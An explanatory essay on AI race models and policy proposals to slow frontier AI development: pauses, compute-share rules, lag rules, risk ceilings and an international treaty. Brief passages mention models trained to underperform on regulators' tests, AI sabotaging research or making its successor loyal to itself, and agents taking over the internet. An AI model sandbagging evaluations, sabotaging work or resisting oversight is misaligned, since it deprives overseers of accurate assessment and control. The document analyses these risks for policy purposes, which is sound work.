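A company that pauses for a year while its rivals carry on may lose its customers and its influence over the technology. Researchers have modelled this problem since at least 2013. In most of their models, competition leads people to accept more risk, but the models differ on how much one cautious company can do about it.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so skipping precautions can make up for a lack of skill. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

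Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

The table applies these rules to two equally skilled teams, using invented safety levels of 0.9 for a careful team and 0.6 for a hasty one. If both teams choose the same level, they are equally likely to finish first.

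| Team A | Team B | Chance of disaster | Value to A if e = 1 | Value to A if e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 10% | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Hasty | Careful | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Careful | Hasty | 40% | 0 | 0.48 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 40% | 0.30 | 0.54 |

When e is 1, each team does better by being hasty, whatever the other does. Both are therefore hasty and get 0.30 each, although they would get 0.45 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When e is 0.2, each team does best by matching the other, so they may both be careful or both be hasty, depending on what each expects the other to do.

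In the full model, teams can choose any safety level. If nobody knows how skilled anyone is, a small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a successful rival. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters only if the team wins, so it costs ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. Safety improves when μ is large, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

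Knowing more about the competition can make things worse. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Adding teams can still reduce the risk slightly when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner among many teams is rarely a weak one. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

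Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. The danger in their model also doesn't depend on time, so we can't use the model to estimate how long a race would last.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to the takeoff model Gan used for safety research. Three companies each choose a fixed share of their compute for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. If they avoid one, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value, and finishing early improves a company's chances. A company that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

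A company will accept another month of delay only if the delay removes enough hazard. If the three companies decided together, they would accept it for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in the cumulative hazard, which covers the cost of receiving their profits a month later. A company deciding alone requires

3 × 0.25 + 7.5 = 8.25 percentage points

The 0.25 triples because a company that slows down also protects its two rivals but doesn't count that benefit. The 7.5 is for the reduced chance of winning the prize.

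| Who decides, and what they count | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company alone | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each alone, but counting the harm to rivals | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Each alone, with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All together, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| All together, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

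The common rule maximises the companies' own combined value, without counting the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Even so, it cuts capability research almost to zero and relies on the growth of compute for further progress.

The common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. In Gan's analysis, ending the contest for the prize accounts for 91 percent of that reduction if it happens first, and 39 percent if the companies have already started counting the harm to one another. The average is 65 percent, so in this scenario the contest matters more than the harm each company ignores. But if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent, and the ignored harm matters more.

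Gan chose a strength of competition that would make companies race through the takeoff in 18 months. He didn't measure how strongly they actually compete, so the model isn't evidence that they will move that fast. It also leaves out the money companies earn from customers during the takeoff, which could change how fast they want to go.

Here too, more competitors raise the risk. Two companies take 28 months to develop the technology, with a 53 percent risk of catastrophe, while four take under 15 months, with an 81 percent risk.

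### Racing towards something nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that reaches it.

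An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of going well, which is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, and a 40 percent chance of going badly, which is worth −20 to everyone. Building it first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so a firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −8, because the firm still faces the disaster and has no chance of the reward. Joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −5, so the firm joins. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in development.

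The model also complicates the case for restricting compute. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they may also make it safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. When there are many firms, extra resources increase the danger.

### When holding back is stable

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can therefore avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

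Let α be the rate at which full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits, β the rate at which it lowers its rival's profits, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. In the simplest version, the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The last column uses invented values of 20 percent a year for α, 10 percent a year for β and one half for g.

| What the firms can sustain | Hazard | Example |
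|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year |
| Racing or pacing | In between | 5–10% a year |
| Pacing only | Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year |

At a hazard of 4 percent a year, both firms in the example race, even though this creates a 33 percent chance of disaster within ten years. They race because they count only their own lost profits, and faster growth is worth more to them than avoiding that loss. At intermediate hazards, both would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race gains little by slowing down alone. Each can deter the other from racing by pacing as long as the other does and racing if the other stops. Above 10 percent, permanent racing is unstable because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

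Greater danger therefore makes companies more likely to cooperate, provided they recognise it. A company head who thinks the risk is 2 percent a year will sometimes race when one who thinks it is 12 percent would hold back. Firms also race if capability is already far ahead of safety, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's models only after a delay, when the models go into use, so a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. If the firms in the example discount future profits by 12 percent a year and the hazard is 5.5 percent, they can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 17 months. At a hazard of 5.1 percent, they can sustain it with a delay of only about three months.

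This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increases the danger. The teams in their analysis can't respond to what they learn about one another's precautions, so they can use the information only to decide when to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, firms can punish a rival that speeds up. AI companies are closer to these firms, because they release models every month or two and can change their plans in between. But unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, there are more than two companies, and what they do affects how fast safety research advances.

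Gan considers extreme openness, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and the published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also raise safety standards, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He admits that staying in the lead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

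The spread of safety frameworks somewhat supports his account. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind the next May. But METR had been promoting such policies to the whole industry, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish them. Competition for staff may have helped the frameworks spread, but the timing alone doesn't distinguish its effect from that of this outside pressure.

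Companies can also copy each other's weaker rules. OpenAI has reserved the right to do so, and GovAI feared that Anthropic's looser 2026 policy would encourage other companies to do the same.

Better safety methods reduce the risk by less if companies respond by going faster. In Gan's model, making every company's safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the pace stayed the same. But the companies respond by putting more compute into capability research, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Because the risk still falls, the race to the top can be worthwhile even if it does nothing to slow development.

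In Gan's model, rivals only partly follow a company that slows down alone. If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. This lowers the risk to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. By his formulas, the cautious company's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent. In a more hopeful model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Such a commitment is hard to make credible, because companies have rewritten their safety policies several times.

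Companies can sometimes resist competitive pressure, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But it released a successor about seven weeks later, and giving up one model is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down for years.

### America's lead over China

Even if every American company agreed to slow down, Chinese companies could carry on. Most estimates put them several months behind.

| Source | Estimated American lead |
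|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| US government testers, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Jake Sullivan, former US national security adviser | About 6 months |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months |

Epoch AI bases its figure on an index of many capability tests. The government's figure, reported in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, covers a single Chinese model, which its maker described as closer to the American models. Sullivan gave his figure at Harvard in October 2026. He also warned against staying ahead at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

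The lead looks smaller on other measures. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a Stanford finding that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead. The lead could still be several months, because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

If the Americans stopped, the Chinese might need longer than six or seven months to catch up. They have less compute, and some of their speed may come from learning from American models. A follower that is six months behind and works half as fast on its own would need a year, which is the delay Gan allowed in his work on deadlines. But a spy could end the lead overnight. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level scale of security on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, while keeping out a determined state requires level five.

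### Should democracies arrive first?

Amodei opposes a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that the leading countries can shape the rules for AI, and that the Chinese Communist Party could use AI to entrench its rule. The worry is reasonable, since a government with AI police and soldiers would need much less cooperation from its people.

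The argument becomes dangerous when people treat losing as the worst possible outcome. Armstrong and colleagues call this an enmity of 1, the level at which both teams in the first table are hasty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and offers more hope that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. In that model too, a country that loses a race that ends safely still gets something, and the less it minds losing, the less reason it has to take risks.

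Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the AI race would bring the expected benefits. To dominate a rival, a country may need AI many generations ahead of the rival's, and theft makes such a lead hard to keep. A rival that feared domination might also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres while it still could. Racing therefore adds a risk of war to the risks from AI itself.

They also argue that racing provokes racing. They score the outcomes for each country as 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. If the rival's choice is fixed, racing is always better. But if a country's own choice affects its rival's, let p be the chance that the rival races when the country races, and q the chance when it holds back. Racing is worth 4 − 3p and holding back is worth 3 − 3q, so holding back is better if

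p − q > 1/3

For example, if the rival would certainly race when challenged but only half the time otherwise, holding back scores 1.5 and racing scores 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of their scores to matter, so the exact threshold means little. The argument depends on how strongly China would respond to American restraint, which is hard to know in advance.

There are some signs that China isn't committed to a race. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier whatever their government's aims, and those aims could change if AGI looked close.

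American companies have helped to create the sense of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out the day after attending President Trump's 2025 inauguration. Addressed to Trump, it read "America Must Win the AI War". Wang's commercial interest is a reason to check the claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

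ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions Anthropic's assumption that the next two years will decide the contest. It points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic's scenarios are set in 2028. His forecast could still come true, since 2027 has not begun. But if the decisive period keeps moving later, a country that sacrifices safety to win it may have to do so again.

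Each side also judges the other's motives. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that a moratorium would mean losing the advantage over China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who saw both the calls to slow down and the refusals to stop as ways of containing China. They have some grounds for this, because Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips. The restrictions could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety research, but they also make it harder to persuade China that a slowdown is meant to benefit it too.

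## Proposals to slow AI development, and what they would achieve

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company four months later. No leading developer paused. By the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading companies were calling for slower progress, and much of the argument was about how much to slow down and how anyone could enforce it.

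### From the pause letter to the Accord

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not call for an immediate one.

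Amodei went further that September. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He writes that AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with similar faults but greater abilities could take over the internet.

His plan begins with independent evaluators working inside each company, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

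Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Altman says he expects progress to remain rapid but thinks it should be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

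On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and independent board-level supervision. The companies also promised to try to keep their AI from hacking systems in unintended ways, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

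The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its reported terms cover how companies check their systems and don't limit how fast companies can improve them, which may be why Meta could sign. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start".

### A pause

The simplest proposal is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing it by allowing companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers. Inspectors would only have to check that the chips were serving customers or idle, and the companies would keep earning money. The group thinks the US government could do this now with almost no preparation.

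A company that expected the ban could generate large amounts of training data beforehand and use it afterwards. Its engineers could also keep finding ways to run existing models with less computation, since that work depends more on people than on chips. Once the ban ended, the company would be able to do more research with the same chips.

A ban that allows AI chips to be used only for serving customers would give safety researchers time but no compute. The government could exempt them, but inspectors would have to tell safety research from capability research, which is much harder than checking that chips are serving customers. The AI Futures Project therefore treats the ban as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

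### Minimum shares of compute

A longer-lasting rule would set how companies divide their compute. The AI Futures Project's example reserves at least 70 percent for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to each company would check the division, and the government would adjust the shares if models still improved too fast.

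The customers' share is open to abuse because a "customer" could be working for the company. An outside firm might pay to use the company's model to produce training data, then sell that data back to the company. The company might also train on records of its customers' conversations. The group would ban both practices and have auditors look for them.

Safety research is harder to police, because many experiments make models both safer and more capable. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But a company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The group would allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals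 a model's design, and start with a safety share of about 5 percent while regulators learn what works.

Companies could also try to hide how capable their models are by training them to do badly on the regulator's tests. The group thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

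Even if everyone obeyed, some of the published safety work would help capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes this help is worth another 5 percent of compute, so capability research effectively gets 10 percent. In Gan's takeoff scenario, capability research gets 50 percent of compute at full speed. By his formulas, cutting that share to 10 percent from the start would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to about 28.

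In Gan's model, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent would also produce safety knowledge about 1.7 times as fast. By the end of the longer takeoff, researchers would have halved the hazard about six times, which is roughly what his ceiling requires, compared with about twice at full speed. A rule that moves compute into safety research can therefore do more good than an equally long delay that doesn't. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the model doesn't show that the 70 and 25 percent shares would be enough.

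### Waiting before a model can work on AI research

Other proposals limit which models may help with AI research, rather than limiting compute. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then often get a model before its developer could use it for research, which would give society more warning of what was coming. The rule would also delay when AI could sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself.

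A fixed lag slows research more when models are improving quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the boost AI gives to research doubles at a steady rate. The table shows how much of the newest model's boost a company could still get from the models it was allowed to use.

| Time for the boost to double | 14-day wait | 90-day wait | Nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 97% | 84% | 59% |
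| Six months | 95% | 71% | 35% |
| Two months | 85% | 36% | 4% |

People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development should expect a nine-month lag to impose little burden, and the AI Futures Project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to them. The group expects the lag to allow faster progress than the compute minimums would at first, but slower progress once models are very capable.

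The shorter of the waits Amodei proposes is 60 to 90 days, and he would let a government agency extend it substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. AI companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code and make chips run more efficiently, and he wants a rule that separates these ordinary uses from the dangerous extreme.

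Auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research, and a company could describe capability research as safety testing or routine software maintenance. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or easy to abuse. Amodei's version would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might also avoid the wait by making many improvements that were each too small to count.

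Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between this wait and Amodei's own recommendation to competition and investor pressure. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems.

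### A ceiling on risk

A government could also cap risk directly and let companies decide how to stay under the cap. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a cap of 1 percent existential risk a month. Companies might then all agree to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, because each would lower its own assessed risk. A company limited only in compute would have little reason to do this. A company with a strong safety case could also move faster under a risk cap, which would leave more time to use capable AI for safety research.

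The group expects companies to need plans for events such as a training run that produces an unexpectedly capable model, and internal rules that make staff follow those plans. The easiest way to evade the risk ceiling would be to persuade the assessors that the risk was lower than it was. Even with honest assessors, companies might need a long delay to stay under the ceiling if safety research turns out to be less productive than Gan assumes.

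### An international halt

The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, China would catch up in about a year, even though the pause would also slow the Chinese companies that learn from American ones. The group thinks an international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4. People could keep using existing AI. Governments would monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022. A hidden cluster of 16 such chips would need roughly five years to reach the training limit.

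A limit on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given result falls by two thirds a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, then after three years a fixed limit allows results that would originally have needed 27 times as much computation. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. That ban would be difficult to enforce, because new ideas are much harder to detect than data centres.

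Checking a foreign government is harder than checking a company, because a government could tamper with its chips or build secret data centres. The AI Futures Project suggests attaching monitoring devices to network cables and modifying data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. Neither method would detect chips that inspectors didn't know about. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a country that hid 4 percent of its chips and used them all for capability research could still do that research at more than a quarter of full speed. Governments have so far taken only small steps towards such checks. Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief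 calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

A halt would also leave many chips available for a sudden acceleration if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter either side from exploiting this.

### How much time the measures would provide

The table compares estimates of how long various measures would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

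| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Compute minimums of 70 and 25 percent | About 10 months |
| American halt until China catches up | About a year |
| International agreement | Years, perhaps decades |

The figures for Anthropic's measures and the 60–90-day wait are medians from the AI Futures Project's model, as reported by Lifland. The estimate for pretraining covers dangerous capabilities in general, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The figure for the compute minimums follows from Gan's formulas. The last two rows are the AI Futures Project's rough judgements. Because the methods differ, the order of the measures is more reliable than the exact gaps between them.

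The waits would delay the full automation of AI research less, by about two weeks for the 14-day wait and about two months for the longer one. The estimates for the longer wait are also based on the assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small. Lifland calls this assumption generous.

Postponing pretraining for six weeks does little to slow AI development, because a company's other research continues in the meantime and pretraining can then use whatever researchers have learned.

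In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. A 14-day wait for each would total 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Even that estimate of the delay is probably too high, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. In the AI Futures Project's model, researchers keep working with the previous AI during each wait, and the delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is only about a third as long.

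A wait of 60 to 90 days provides about as much delay as the four-month pause that cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent in Gan's model. Unlike that pause, the wait doesn't move compute to safety research, so it should reduce the risk by less. But a company can start using it almost at once and lengthen it later.

### Slow down, pause or stop

Amodei rejects halting AI development, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe people can't build AI safely. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. To control the pace, he wants governments to block models whose safety and security haven't kept up with their capabilities, whereas the AI Futures Project prefers to limit research compute.

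Mowshowitz agrees that careful developers can reduce the risk, but objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while asking everyone to be careful. If its standards are still far too low, as he believes, rivals who copy both its speed and its standards will not make the world safe.

The AI Futures Project proposes pausing AI research before negotiating with China. When the group published its proposals for domestic rules, its members disagreed about whether it was worth slowing AI development aggressively yet. By December, Lifland was saying that the group wanted a pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious. Under this plan, if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

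Lifland thinks safety research needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he expects that making the risk very small would require an agreement with China. Amodei also wants international coordination, but he devotes little of his second essay to it. He hopes that a year or two is enough time for safety research, in which case an American slowdown might almost suffice. Supporters of the draft treaty want a halt that could last for decades.

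Häggström wants companies to stop now, even if they have to do it alone. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50, but after reading about the 14-day wait he changed this to 85. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which Scott Alexander opposed in a recent essay and Mowshowitz defended.

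The fog comparison is persuasive if a driver can learn nothing by moving forward slowly. Amodei thinks developers can learn a great deal from each new model. The disagreement is partly about whether the next model might cause a catastrophe, and on present evidence neither man can be sure. If one company stopped alone, its rivals would also continue, and in Gan's model most of the danger would remain. Gan doesn't model whether the shock of such a decision would persuade governments to act, as supporters of SURA hope.

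### Money and market power

Investors have financed data centres because they expect much better models, and some would probably stop if a long pause put those models years away. The compute minimums partly address this concern, because companies could still use most of their chips to earn money from customers. Berkowitz suggests that the real choice may be between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches".

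Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait, having fallen below their offer price the week before. Shares move for many reasons, and a two-week wait gives up very little, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause. Less investment would reduce the stock of chips that could drive a sudden acceleration later, but it would also leave companies with less money for safety research.

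David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that protect them from competitors. In September he challenged them to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. Anthropic has since taken some small voluntary steps.

Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, because a freeze on new models would preserve the position of whoever had the best ones. Small companies would also find it harder than large ones to pay for outside auditors and elaborate safety documents. But the AI Futures Project's proposed rules apply to frontier companies, so smaller ones could keep improving their models until they caught up. Their progress would weaken the leaders' position, but it would also gradually use up the time gained by the slowdown.

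### Bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which fits Amodei's view that federal rules should be a minimum. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to the pacing proposals because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the entire full-speed takeoff in the AI Futures Project's example.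 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and ban superintelligent AI.
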